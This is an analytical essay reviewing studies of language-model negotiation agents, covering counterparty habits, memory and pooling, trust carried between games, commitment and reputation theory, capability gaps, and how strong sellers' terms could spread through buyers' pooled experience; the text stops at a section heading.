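A language-model negotiator can treat all its counterparties alike for two reasons. It may have learned habits in training, such as opening high and conceding slowly, that it uses with everyone. Or it may remember earlier deals and apply their lessons to whoever comes next, which is pooling. Habits can be observed by having an agent with no memory negotiate with different kinds of counterparty. Testing the effect of memory requires the same agent to negotiate repeatedly, so that earlier deals can affect the terms of later ones.

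### Habits that every counterparty meets

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, a test in which 13 language models bargained over a price with a program. The program had a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). It followed fixed rules to make offers, accept or walk away, and GPT-5.2 only put these decisions into words. Each model played the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller, with no memory of earlier ones. In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides.

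The program came in six families, which the models couldn't see:

| Family | What drives its offers | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | mainly its own hidden traits | its stance |
| Taciturn | mainly its own hidden traits | little |
| Expressive | mainly the model's recent moves | its stance |
| Strategic | mainly the model's recent moves | little |
| Stochastic | hidden traits, with noisy prices | weak hints |
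| Adversarial | hardball tactics | pressure |

Zhang and colleagues calculated two standard deviations for each of four measures. The first shows how much a typical model's results varied across the six families, and the second shows how much the models' averages varied from one another. The table gives the first divided by the second, so a low ratio means the model mattered more than the counterparty. The last column repeats the calculation without GPT-4o-mini, using the published figures for each model.

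| Measure | All 13 models | Without GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| share of deals in which the program accepted the model's offer | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| share of the available gain the model won when it made a deal | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| how often the model went beyond its own price limit | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| how often the model recognised that no deal was possible and ended the talks | 0.12 | 0.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's identity explains two to eight times more variation than the counterparty's family. Much of that gap comes from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that reached a deal in only 52 per cent of the negotiations where one was possible, while every other model did so in at least 95 per cent. Among the other twelve models, the counterparty's family explained about as much of the variation in whose offer closed the deal as the model's identity did, and nearly as much of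 the variation in the share won. But some of the variation between families is due to chance, because each average covers only about 200 negotiations.

The models' styles were more consistent than these ratios suggest. In one negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling and could accept no less than about 50, while the buyer would pay up to about 83. It opened at 88, then came down to 83 and then 79, which the buyer accepted. Gemma 4, in a similar position, opened at 75 and dropped straight to 68. Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five such styles, and no model changed style between families or between the roles of buyer and seller.

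Twelve of the 13 models also won a larger share as sellers than as buyers. If two such models bargained with each other for the first time, a price that favoured the seller could already look like a convention. The sellers' advantage may come from what models have learned about how sellers behave, or from the range of prices the test allowed.

### Noticing differences without using them

Despite their habits, all 13 models responded to what the program's messages revealed about its stance, but they did worse as a result. They won between 1 and 7 percentage points less of the available gain than they did with families whose messages revealed little, and the loss was statistically clear for nine of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the prices, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each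 won 4 points more in the deals they made.

The stronger models' estimates of the program's hidden traits also did not improve over ten rounds. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the most accurate probabilities that the evidence allowed closed only 1 per cent of the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal strategy. Revealing the actual traits closed the whole gap, so the model could adapt its bargaining to a counterparty whose traits it knew, but not when it was uncertain about them.

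Even good information about the other side's priorities may not help an agent negotiate a deal with many terms. In Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, two agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the model and the warranty. Each agent's priorities were random and private, but in some conditions one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's. An agent with this summary should be able to concede terms it cares little about in exchange for something it values. In the table, 0 is the least an agent would accept and 1 is its ideal contract.

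| Who received the summary | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the summaries, and even agents without summaries inferred the other side's priorities better than chance. But sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted without gaining much on their own priorities, while buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. In the 30/50/70 game, such a seller would correctly conclude that the buyer will accept 50, but would still ask for only 30.

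This difference between buyers and sellers appeared in every condition, so an agent's role seems to have determined how it used its information. The difference favoured buyers here but sellers in TERMS-Bench, so neither result shows a general habit of language models. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to plan what they would give and ask for before each offer. Deals became no more efficient, and the share of informed pairs that failed to agree rose from 13 to 20 per cent.

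In 123 deals for a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price anyone proposed and depended only weakly on how much either side cared about price. If agents choose their opening offers by habit and those offers determine the price, counterparties with very different priorities will get similar terms. But the opening prices weren't randomized, and an agent that opens high may also concede slowly, so the opening offer may not have caused the final price.

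### A year of buying from the same suppliers

The agents in these two studies had no history to learn from. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), each agent ran online shops for a simulated year and could buy from 576 suppliers. Eighteen models each played the simulation five times.

A program that builds on the TERMS-Bench design set the suppliers' prices. Each reorder of an item started a new negotiation, but each supplier's hidden minimum price for that item stayed the same all year, so the supplier could again accept a price it had accepted before. Several suppliers served each category, and the agent could use one supplier's terms as leverage against another. When the transcript grew too long, the software deleted the oldest part, but the agent could keep up to 20 notes.

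Fan and colleagues measured learning by comparing the price of each repeat order with the lowest price the agent had already paid that supplier for that item. They divided the average overpayment by what it would have been if the same prices had come in random order. An agent whose prices go 60, 50, 40 scores below 1, and one whose prices go 40, 50, 60 scores above 1.

Across 8,647 repeat orders from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 models scored above 1, and the median was 1.37. Fifteen models did worse than random order by more than two standard deviations. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, at 0.83, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 0.92, scored below 1. Fan and colleagues mostly work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so an independent test of Qwen's leading score would be useful.

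One agent bought the same item nine times from the supplier Ridge Express, whose minimum price was ¥101.27. After several deals close to that price, the agent accepted a much higher quote, and the prices it paid afterward never came back down. The supplier's program drew a new opening quote for each negotiation, which may explain some of the variation in prices, but not why they tended to rise.

Fan and colleagues can't tell whether the models lost the old prices when the software trimmed their transcripts or still had them and failed to use them. Notes would have prevented the loss, but reading and writing them made up only 2.1 per cent of all tool calls. Either way, most agents didn't reliably apply a supplier's terms even to that same supplier, so the problem wasn't that they applied those terms too readily to the next one.

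The models also did not become more selective about which suppliers they dealt with. About a quarter of the suppliers were frauds that overcharged, delivered too little or sent defective goods. For 17 of the 18 models, frauds made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. Some frauds were hard to identify because the warehouse mixed stock from different suppliers and nothing linked a returned item to its supplier.

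Bargaining results again varied more between models than between types of honest supplier. On a scale where 1 means buying at the supplier's minimum price and accepting the first quote scores about 0.5, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.20, compared with 0.05 between the easiest and hardest of six supplier types. This comparison doesn't depend on one very weak model, but it averages over all 18 models for each supplier type, which can hide how individual models responded. A model's rank could shift by as many as 13 places from one supplier type to another.

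The main learning measure covers only repeat orders from the same supplier, so it doesn't show whether a good price from one supplier changed what an agent asked of the next. The two sides also couldn't develop a convention, because the suppliers' minimum prices never changed.

### When trust carries over but agreement doesn't

Ensuring that agents remember something about each counterparty is not enough either. In Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the same five agents negotiated 20 different projects in a row. Each deal covered five issues and needed four votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but each project had at least one deal that the four honest agents could all accept and pass on their own.

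After each game, every agent gave each of the others a trust score, and only these scores carried over to the next game. By the fifth game, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82 per cent of assessments in the main setting. They also used the scores to some extent, accepting proposals from trusted agents more often than similarly acceptable ones from distrusted agents.

The table shows how often games ended in a deal when agents chose their own criteria for trust. One setting had two honest agents told to bargain hard, and the other had one. "Guidance" means the prompt explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting. As a control, some agents received the guidance with random scores.

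| Model and setting | No scores | Scores | Scores and guidance | Random scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% | 55.5% |

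Scores without guidance never produced a statistically clear improvement, however the agents assessed trust. To test whether guidance had simply improved the scores, Sarker and colleagues gave scores that Grok agents had formed without guidance to agents that had it. With one hard bargainer, the agreement rate rose by 17 to 31 percentage points, depending on how the agents had assessed trust. The scores had therefore already contained useful information that the agents without guidance had not used. With two hard bargainers, the gains were only 4 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

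The agents' reasoning suggests why trust alone had so little effect. Some agents trusted the proposer but still held out for better terms. Others rejected a proposal that could have passed without the saboteur's vote, because they assumed the saboteur would vote against it and make it fail. An agent can also trust a counterparty to bargain in good faith without knowing which split that counterparty expects. A record of past demands would be more useful for that, but agents in this study couldn't carry one from game to game.

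### Agents that use the pool's custom on purpose

Treating counterparties alike can also be a deliberate strategy. The GLEE Competition, which ended in August 2026, matched each agent with a changing pool of people and other agents. In its bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a pot that could lose value each round. The organisers judged each agent's payoff against those of other players in the same role and version of the game.

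Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered an agent that followed written rules and used no language model during play. They first studied what players had earned in tens of thousands of earlier games, most of which had ended near an equal split. For a pot of 100, the agent's demand could be at most

$$\min\big(\max(\min(e,70),\,p,\,52),\,80\big),$$

where *e* is the share that equilibrium theory gives the proposer, and *p* is a target based on past play. Early in a game, *p* was roughly the payoff that only a tenth of earlier players in the same position had beaten. It fell in later rounds to a payoff that three-quarters had beaten. If theory gave the proposer 40 but the target was 55, the agent could ask for 55.

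In theory, a proposer's share can be less than 40 when the other side will make the last offer. But if most opponents accept something close to half anyway, a proposer who asks for only 40 earns less than it could. The agent therefore used the pool's convention as players in Young's model use their samples of past demands, without needing to consider the convention fair or know how it arose.

Opponents in this pool strongly favoured an equal split. In one group of games, they accepted 83 per cent of first offers that gave them exactly half, but only 61 per cent of offers that gave them 48. But always opening with half was not the best policy. A version that did this and also accepted lower offers early scored about 2 percentile points worse per game.

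The agent based its terms on the whole pool but adjusted them for groups and individual opponents. It never offered less than 37 to a known human, 26 to a known artificial agent, or 32 to an opponent of unknown type. These minimums came from research on the ultimatum game, where people often refuse very unequal offers, and not from how people and agents had behaved in this pool. The agent also kept information on individual opponents once it had met them 25 times.

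Srivastava and Aqlan's account finished 26th of 71. In replays of past games, removing both the pool-based rules and the fixed limits lowered results by 3 to 4 percentile points per game, although the replays may exaggerate such effects. Removing only the pool-based rules lowered them by about 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore came from the fixed limits, such as 52 and 70, which reflected a rough idea of the custom. The final ranking is a less reliable guide, because two copies that used the same bargaining rules finished with ratings of 1,987 and 2,231.

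A pool's customs can also change quickly. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes an agent called Milton that used recent games to estimate which offers opponents would accept. Over 18 hours, the same named opponents went from accepting 45 per cent of nearly equal offers to accepting 33 per cent. Predictions were most accurate when the weight of each observation was halved every four hours.

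On 28 August, Milton ranked 11th of 460 agents in bargaining. Two days later it ranked 96th of 488, although its rules had not changed and it still received about 49 per cent of the pot on average. Galat and Rizoiu attribute the fall to changes in the pool of agents, because the ratings of their four other agents fell at the same time.

Learning from recent games could also mislead an agent. Galat and Rizoiu tested a more detailed model of what an agent could expect after rejecting an offer, using data from a period when opponents were becoming tougher. The model undervalued holding out, so the agent asked for too little and accepted offers too readily. They dropped the model.

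## Why do strong agents get their terms?

A strong agent may get better terms because it has a better disagreement payoff, so it loses less if talks fail. It may have committed itself to a demand, so the other side can only accept or go without. Or it may be more skilled, making better offers and decisions than another agent would in the same position. One company can have all three advantages, but a counterparty has to respond to each differently. For example, a buyer with a weak model can switch to a better one, but that won't help much against a seller who really has another buyer waiting.

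### A better alternative

When two sides divide a fixed total, the Nash bargaining solution gives each side its disagreement payoff plus half of what is left. Suppose the seller in the 30/50/70 game can get 40 units elsewhere and the buyer can get nothing elsewhere. Half of the remaining 60 units is 30, so the seller's alternative raises its share from 50 to 70, even though the seller never uses it. If players can demand only 30, 50 or 70, the solution gives the seller 70 and the buyer 30 once the seller's alternative is worth more than 20 units.

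Learners can reach the same result without calculating it, because a seller with a good alternative is slower to concede. A seller with no alternative who is used to getting 70 drops to 50 once 29 per cent of the buyers in its sample have asked for 50. A seller with 40 units to fall back on loses only 10 by holding out against such a buyer, so it drops to 50 only when such buyers make up 67 per cent of its sample. The alternative also makes an equal split easier to upset. Sellers used to getting 50 start asking for 70 once a third of the buyers in their sample have asked for 30 by mistake, compared with 71 per cent if the sellers had no alternative.

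Anbarci and Feltovich found that people exploit a better disagreement payoff less than theory predicts. Liang and Xu (2026) found a similar pattern in language models when one side lost less by waiting. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they ran 9,840 negotiations in which one model sold goods to another and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Failure to agree always paid zero, but they varied how much each side lost by waiting. When the seller kept 90 per cent of its profit for each extra round of talks and the buyer kept 40 per cent, the buyer's share of the gains in the theoretical benchmark was about 13 per cent, but models playing the buyer got 40 per cent on average. With the two rates reversed, the benchmark share was 91 per cent and the models got 71 per cent.

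Of the factors varied in the main runs, patience affected the division most, though it accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation in buyers' shares. Liang and Xu point out that a company can tell its agent to be patient no matter how much delay would cost it. But their prompts presented the same figures to both agents as facts, whereas a real counterparty would need some reason to believe that the agent was willing to wait.

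### A record of never giving way

A buyer that is certain the seller will ask for 70 does best by asking for 30. A seller that could publicly bind itself to that demand would therefore get 70 every time. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) proved that a patient player can get nearly as much without binding itself.

In one model, a player faces a series of opponents who each play only once but can see everything that happened before. If the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the player will always make the move it would most like to commit to, then the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium has a lower bound. That bound approaches the full value of commitment as the player becomes more patient.

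In the 30/50/70 game, suppose a seller asks for either 50 or 70 and meets a new buyer each round. Buyers start out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that the seller is stubborn and will always ask for 70, and a 99 per cent chance that it is an ordinary seller that does whatever earns it the most over time.

A buyer who asks for 50 is in effect refusing to concede, and this makes sense only if the buyer thinks the chance of hearing 70 is at most 40 per cent. If the seller asks for 70 anyway, the deal fails and later buyers become more suspicious. Let μ be the probability that the seller is stubborn, as buyers see it before the round, and let $p$ be the overall probability that the seller asks for 70. A stubborn seller is certain to ask for 70, so Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

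$$\mu'=\frac{\mu}{p}\;\geq\;\frac{\mu}{0.4}=2.5\,\mu.$$

Each time a buyer refuses and the seller demands 70, the suspicion therefore grows by a factor of at least 2.5. Starting from 1 per cent, it rises to at least 2.5, 6.25, 15.6, 39.1 and then 97.7 per cent. Once it passes 40 per cent, every later buyer asks for 30, so at most five buyers can refuse. There may be fewer refusals, because a buyer who expects even an ordinary seller to ask for 70 concedes immediately. Even if the initial suspicion were one in a million, at most 15 buyers would refuse.

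An ordinary seller can take advantage of this by imitating a stubborn one. At worst, it earns nothing for five rounds and 70 in every round after that. If γ is again the weight on future rewards, its average payoff is at least

$$70\,\gamma^5,$$

or about 41 when γ is 0.9 and 67 when γ is 0.99. Imitation is sure to beat a steady 50 if γ is above about 0.935.

The buyers would do better as a group if they all held out, but a buyer who plays only once has no reason to lose a deal for the benefit of later buyers. A buyer who expected to meet the seller again might refuse a deal now to get better terms later, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

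Buyers also need to see the deals that failed. In a marketplace that published only completed deals, the seller's refusals to lower its demand would leave no record. Fudenberg and Levine had to modify their result for games in which players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies can then look the same. For example, if buyers stay away from a seller because they expect it to ask for 70, the seller can't earn a reputation for asking 50, even if it now wants one, because nobody sees what it would have asked for.

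### Learners facing an agent that doesn't learn

The buyers in this argument reason about what kind of seller they face, but simpler learners can concede without doing so. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulated Q-learners in several two-player games. Some learners maximised their average reward, and others disliked losses more than they valued equal gains, as people often do. The simulations also included an agent that knew the payoffs and never learned. This agent worked out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then chose the action that would leave it best off.

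In the battle of the sexes, this rule always chooses the agent's favourite meeting place. When agents had no memory of earlier rounds, the fixed agent got its preferred outcome against every type of learner. It also had a clear advantage in Chicken, where the learners had to yield to avoid a crash. In the 30/50/70 game, the same rule would always ask for 70, because the best reply to 70 is 30. A Q-learner facing it would earn something only by asking for 30, so it would eventually settle on that.

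The fixed agent's advantage disappeared when it met a copy of itself. In the battle of the sexes, each copy insisted on its own favourite outcome, and both earned nothing for the entire run. In Chicken, neither yielded and both kept losing. Two sellers known for being stubborn can both prosper because they deal with different buyers, but a stubborn seller and a stubborn buyer would never make a deal.

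These simulations show that commitment can work even if nobody recognises it as commitment. A learner only needs to discover that conceding yields a higher payoff than holding out. But the fixed agent also had an advantage in knowledge, because its programmers had given it the payoffs, which the learners had to discover from experience.

### Better models get better prices

To isolate skill, an experimenter has to give different models the same goods to trade and the same alternatives. *Project Deal* (2026) came close to this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals for them without consulting them again.

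Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. In the version whose deals people carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other versions, Anthropic randomly gave each participant either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

Anthropic compared prices for the same item across the four markets and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Both differences were statistically significant and large compared with the median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

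A broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same buyer and seller both times. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 through Haiku and $65 through Opus. Haiku asked for $40 and came down, while Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up. That competition also helped Opus by giving it a better alternative to any single offer.

The agents chose whom to deal with, so the estimates may reflect skill at finding good opportunities as well as skill at haggling. Raw averages can be more misleading. When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of changing the buyer's model, which suggests the two groups of deals involved different items.

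People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse, which would have given them little reason to change agents. On a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

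Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference either. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Once those prices were accounted for, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. At least among friendly colleagues trading small items, a better model apparently helps more than an instruction to be tough.

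### Larger totals and smaller shares

More capable models also tend to get better terms in tests with invented transactions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. They also compared six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, whether they negotiated with other Qwen2.5 models or with DeepSeek-R1.

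The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was buying, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was selling. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, so a capable seller may simply have had more information to use.

An agent that holds out for a better price can lose the deal, so good prices don't guarantee a good overall result. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest at moving prices in its own favour, but it closed fewer deals than average as a seller. GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit.

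A more capable agent can also increase the total available to both sides. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, more than 30 models played over 5,000 games in which they divided items, negotiated treaties or allocated a shared budget. The researchers measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. As capability rose, agents wasted less of the possible gains, but stronger agents also extracted more from weaker ones. The most capable models of the time had already shifted from fair to exploitative play. Differences in capability mattered less in treaty negotiations than in the other two games.

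The weaker side can therefore end up worse off even though the total is larger. Suppose two weak agents waste 20 of 100 units and get 40 each. If a stronger agent replaces one of them and the new pair wastes nothing, but the stronger agent takes 65, the weaker agent gets 35.

Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its results in these games. Similarly, Liang and Xu found that more reasoning effort shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations with copies of itself but didn't change how the copies divided the gains. More thinking time alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model a better bargainer.

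### Why model rankings don't settle the split

The supply-contract experiments also paired different models with each other. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2 per cent of the gains. When the roles were reversed, GPT-5.2 got 52.3 per cent as the buyer. The stronger model did better in both roles. As a seller, GPT-5.2 also held out slightly longer than GPT-5-mini, so some of its advantage may come from a greater willingness to wait rather than from skill.

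The pattern was less simple across providers. The table shows the buyer's percentage of the gains for every pairing of three flagship models. A company's general ranking of its own models doesn't indicate how these three should compare.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buying | Gemini-3-Pro buying | Qwen3-Max buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

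Qwen3-Max gave up the most as a seller and got the most as a buyer, regardless of which model it faced. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest model in pairings across providers, where it won an average of 67 per cent as a buyer. But that average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, and Qwen3-Max got more than Gemini-3-Pro when both bought from the same seller.

The three models were almost equally good at finding profitable contracts. Each captured at least 98 per cent of the possible gains when bargaining with a copy of itself. The division of those gains differed much more between models and depended on each model's role, which a general measure of ability would not show.

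The prompt and the form of communication also affected the results. When agents could exchange only numbers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. These results therefore describe bargaining under one set of instructions, and a different prompt could change which model got better terms.

Weak models also lose money through simple mistakes. In the main self-play runs, the three oldest or least capable models accepted contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The flagship models never did. Even without improving the agent's negotiating skill, an owner can prevent most of these losses by checking the profit on every contract before the agent accepts it.

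### Whose label does a mixed group adopt?

A model can also influence a group without getting better terms from anyone. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng et al., 2026) tested this with a version of the naming game played by different models. It used a strong, a medium and a weak model from each of seven families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini.

Each group had 24 agents, eight for each of the three models in a family. Agents chose between three meaningless five-letter labels and remembered the last 20 they had heard. Before the game began, the program filled each agent's memory with copies of the label assigned to its model. It then repeatedly picked a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker chose a label, and the listener added it to memory in place of the oldest one.

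In each family, the strongest model's label won most often over 108 trials, followed by the medium model's and then the weakest's. With Gemma 4, for example, the largest model's label won 78 per cent of trials, compared with the third expected by chance. The strongest model also won most trials when only two models took part, with Opus 5's label beating Haiku 4.5's in 81 per cent.

Three models of similar size from different families produced no clear winner. Their labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of trials. As in the supply-contract negotiations, a model's rank within its family was more informative than a comparison across families. This test included only three open-weight models, so it doesn't rule out an effect from large gaps between families.

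#### Assertion strength

Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how strongly a model favours the label it remembers most often. Let $m_k$ be the share of an agent's memory taken up by label $k$. The model of its behaviour makes the probability that it says this label

$$x_k=m_k\left[1+w\left(m_k-\sum_l m_l^2\right)\right],$$

where $w$ is the agent's assertion strength. If $w$ is zero, the agent says each label as often as it appears in memory. A higher $w$ makes it favour the majority label more. Suppose 60 per cent of an agent's memory is one label and the rest is another. The formula has it say the majority label 60 per cent of the time if $w$ is zero, 72 per cent with the value estimated for the smallest Gemma 4 model, and 77 per cent with the value for the largest.

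| Family | Largest model | Medium model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

Each model's agents start with only their own label in memory. Once they see other labels, agents with high assertion strength mostly keep using their original one, while those with low assertion strength repeat the new labels sooner. The stronger model's label is therefore more likely to spread. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models keep their original labels because they are better at finding and continuing patterns in a prompt, but they haven't tested that explanation separately.

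A strong model's agents don't always stick with their original label, however. They also start using other labels during the game, and if another label becomes the majority in their memories, they promote that one instead. This helps explain why the smallest model won 7 to 9 per cent of trials in the three families in the table. The theory treats each label as though it always had the strength of the model that introduced it, so it fits these trials poorly. A version that tracks which agents are currently using each label fits them better, but it no longer predicts which label will win.

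The estimates of $w$ also came from the same trials that the theory was meant to explain. They are consistent with the results, but they don't show that measuring a model's assertion strength in advance would predict its influence. For families available only through a company's interface, the method couldn't distinguish the strongest model from the medium one.

#### No payoffs at stake

As in the earlier naming games, agents gave up nothing by adopting another label. Here the prompt didn't mention a reward or ask them to agree, so the results don't show which model would get better terms in bargaining.

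In bargaining, an agent that repeats the majority's demand can do as badly as one that copies its partner. Suppose a buyer in the 30/50/70 game remembers that sellers asked for 70 in 12 deals and 50 in 8. If the buyer repeated the most common demand, it would ask for 70 and get nothing from either kind of seller. Its best reply is to ask for 30.

A stronger model could even end up worse off because it reads the record better. If it recognises the sellers' pattern sooner, it also starts asking for 30 sooner. Similarly, members of a minority can end up with less because they learn about the majority before the majority learns about them.

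## How could the terms of a few strong agents reach everyone else?

A strong seller can change what other sellers earn without meeting them, because they deal with the same buyers. If buyers learn from the strong seller to ask for less, and then ask for less everywhere, the other sellers can start asking for more. This happens only if buyers at least partly pool their experience of different sellers.

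### A worked example

Suppose the buyers and sellers in a large market play the 30/50/70 game and have settled on 50/50. A fifth of the sellers then become strong, which here means they ask for 70 in every negotiation. They may have committed to that demand or have an alternative worth more than 50 units. They also negotiate three times as often as ordinary sellers. Each buyer keeps one long record of all sellers' demands, including demands that didn't lead to a deal, and makes the best reply to it.

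If a fraction $f$ of sellers are strong and each negotiates $k$ times as often as an ordinary seller, their share of a buyer's record is

$$\frac{fk}{fk+1-f}.$$

With $f=0.2$ and $k=3$, the share is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The terms then spread as follows:

1. Asking for 50 now earns a buyer 28.6 units on average, while asking for 30 earns 30. Buyers therefore ask every seller for 30.
2. Ordinary sellers still ask for 50 at first, which leaves 20 units unclaimed in each of their deals. But they hear only demands of 30, so they learn to ask for 70.
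3. The strong sellers leave the market. Buyers still hear only 70 and sellers still hear only 30, so nobody gains by changing their demand alone.

Ordinary sellers end up with 70 units a deal instead of 50, without losing any deals during the change. The strong sellers do lose deals at first, because they make none until buyers begin to concede.

If the strong sellers leave before ordinary sellers have raised their demands, a buyer goes back to asking for 50 once new demands of 50 have replaced only about a fifteenth of its record.

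A buyer who could tell the two kinds of seller apart would ask strong sellers for 30 and ordinary sellers for 50, and would average 41.4 units. If every buyer did this, ordinary sellers would keep getting requests for 50, and the strong sellers' terms wouldn't spread. A single buyer who did it would benefit only for a while, because the other buyers would still teach ordinary sellers to ask for 70.

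### When pooling protects buyers

If only 10 per cent of sellers are strong, they make up 25 per cent of a buyer's record. Buyers still earn more by asking for 50 than by conceding, so they ask every seller for 50 and the strong sellers get no deals.

| Strong sellers | Share of buyers' records | Average from asking for 50 | What pooling buyers ask for | Average for a buyer who tells sellers apart |
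|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 37.5 | 50 | 45 |
| 20% | 43% | 28.6 | 30 | 41.4 |

The change comes when strong sellers pass 40 per cent of the record, which happens once

$$f>\frac{2}{2+3k}.$$

If strong sellers negotiate as often as everyone else, they have to make up 40 per cent of all sellers. If they negotiate three times as often, 18 per cent is enough, and if they negotiate 50 times as often, just over 1 per cent is enough. A few very large sellers can therefore have the same effect as a large minority of ordinary size.

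Below that point, pooling makes buyers firmer than any of them would choose to be individually. With 10 per cent strong sellers, a buyer who learned to recognise them would concede to them and average 45 units instead of 37.5. If all buyers learned to do so, the strong sellers would get 70. If buyers can't tell them apart, strong sellers that need the deals may have to come down to 50, and buyers then get 50 from every seller. Sellers with an alternative worth more than 50 will go elsewhere.

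### Changing the assumptions

A better fallback isn't always enough for a strong seller's terms to start spreading. As the last section showed, a learning seller with 40 units to fall back on stops demanding 70 once two-thirds of its buyers ask for 50. In an established 50/50 market, all of its buyers ask for 50, so the seller would give way before they did unless it had also committed itself to 70.

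Short memories make the process less uniform but needn't stop it. Suppose everyone remembers ten demands and 43 per cent of the demands buyers hear are for 70. About 44 per cent of buyers will remember at least five demands for 70 and concede by asking for 30. Another 25 per cent will remember exactly four, and for them asking for 30 or 50 has the same expected payoff. If half of this group concede, 56 per cent of all buyers ask for 30. An ordinary seller should ask for 70 only if more than 71 per cent of buyers concede, so most sellers keep asking for 50. But about one seller in nine will, by chance, remember eight or more buyers asking for 30 and switch to 70. This raises the share of demands for 70 from 43 to 49 per cent, so about 71 per cent of buyers now concede, and about 40 per cent of ordinary sellers switch. After a few more rounds, nearly everyone has switched.

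Partial pooling can stop the spread if buyers and sellers meet repeatedly. Suppose a buyer gives the general record the same weight as ten earlier meetings with each seller. It asks for 30 when it first meets an ordinary seller, but once that seller demands 50, its estimate for that seller falls from 43 to 39 per cent and it asks for 50 from then on. If every pair meets at least twice, ordinary sellers face a demand of 30 in at most half of their deals, so on average they have no reason to raise their own demands. If the general record counts for 50 meetings instead, the buyer asks for 30 in the first four meetings, and the terms can spread when pairs meet up to five times.

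Buyers could also count each seller once, however often it negotiates. Strong sellers would then make up only 20 per cent of the record, and buyers would keep asking for 50 units. Each buyer would average 28.6 units a deal instead of 30, but ordinary sellers would still accept 50.

If buyers can see which sellers are strong, they concede only to those sellers. A visible mark that doesn't match strength can lead them to concede to ordinary sellers too. Suppose 10 per cent of sellers are strong, and half of all sellers, including all the strong ones, are in the city. If buyers kept one record for the whole market, they would hold at 50. If they keep separate records for city and country, strong sellers make up 43 per cent of the city record, and buyers concede to every city seller, including the ordinary ones.

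### Power by association

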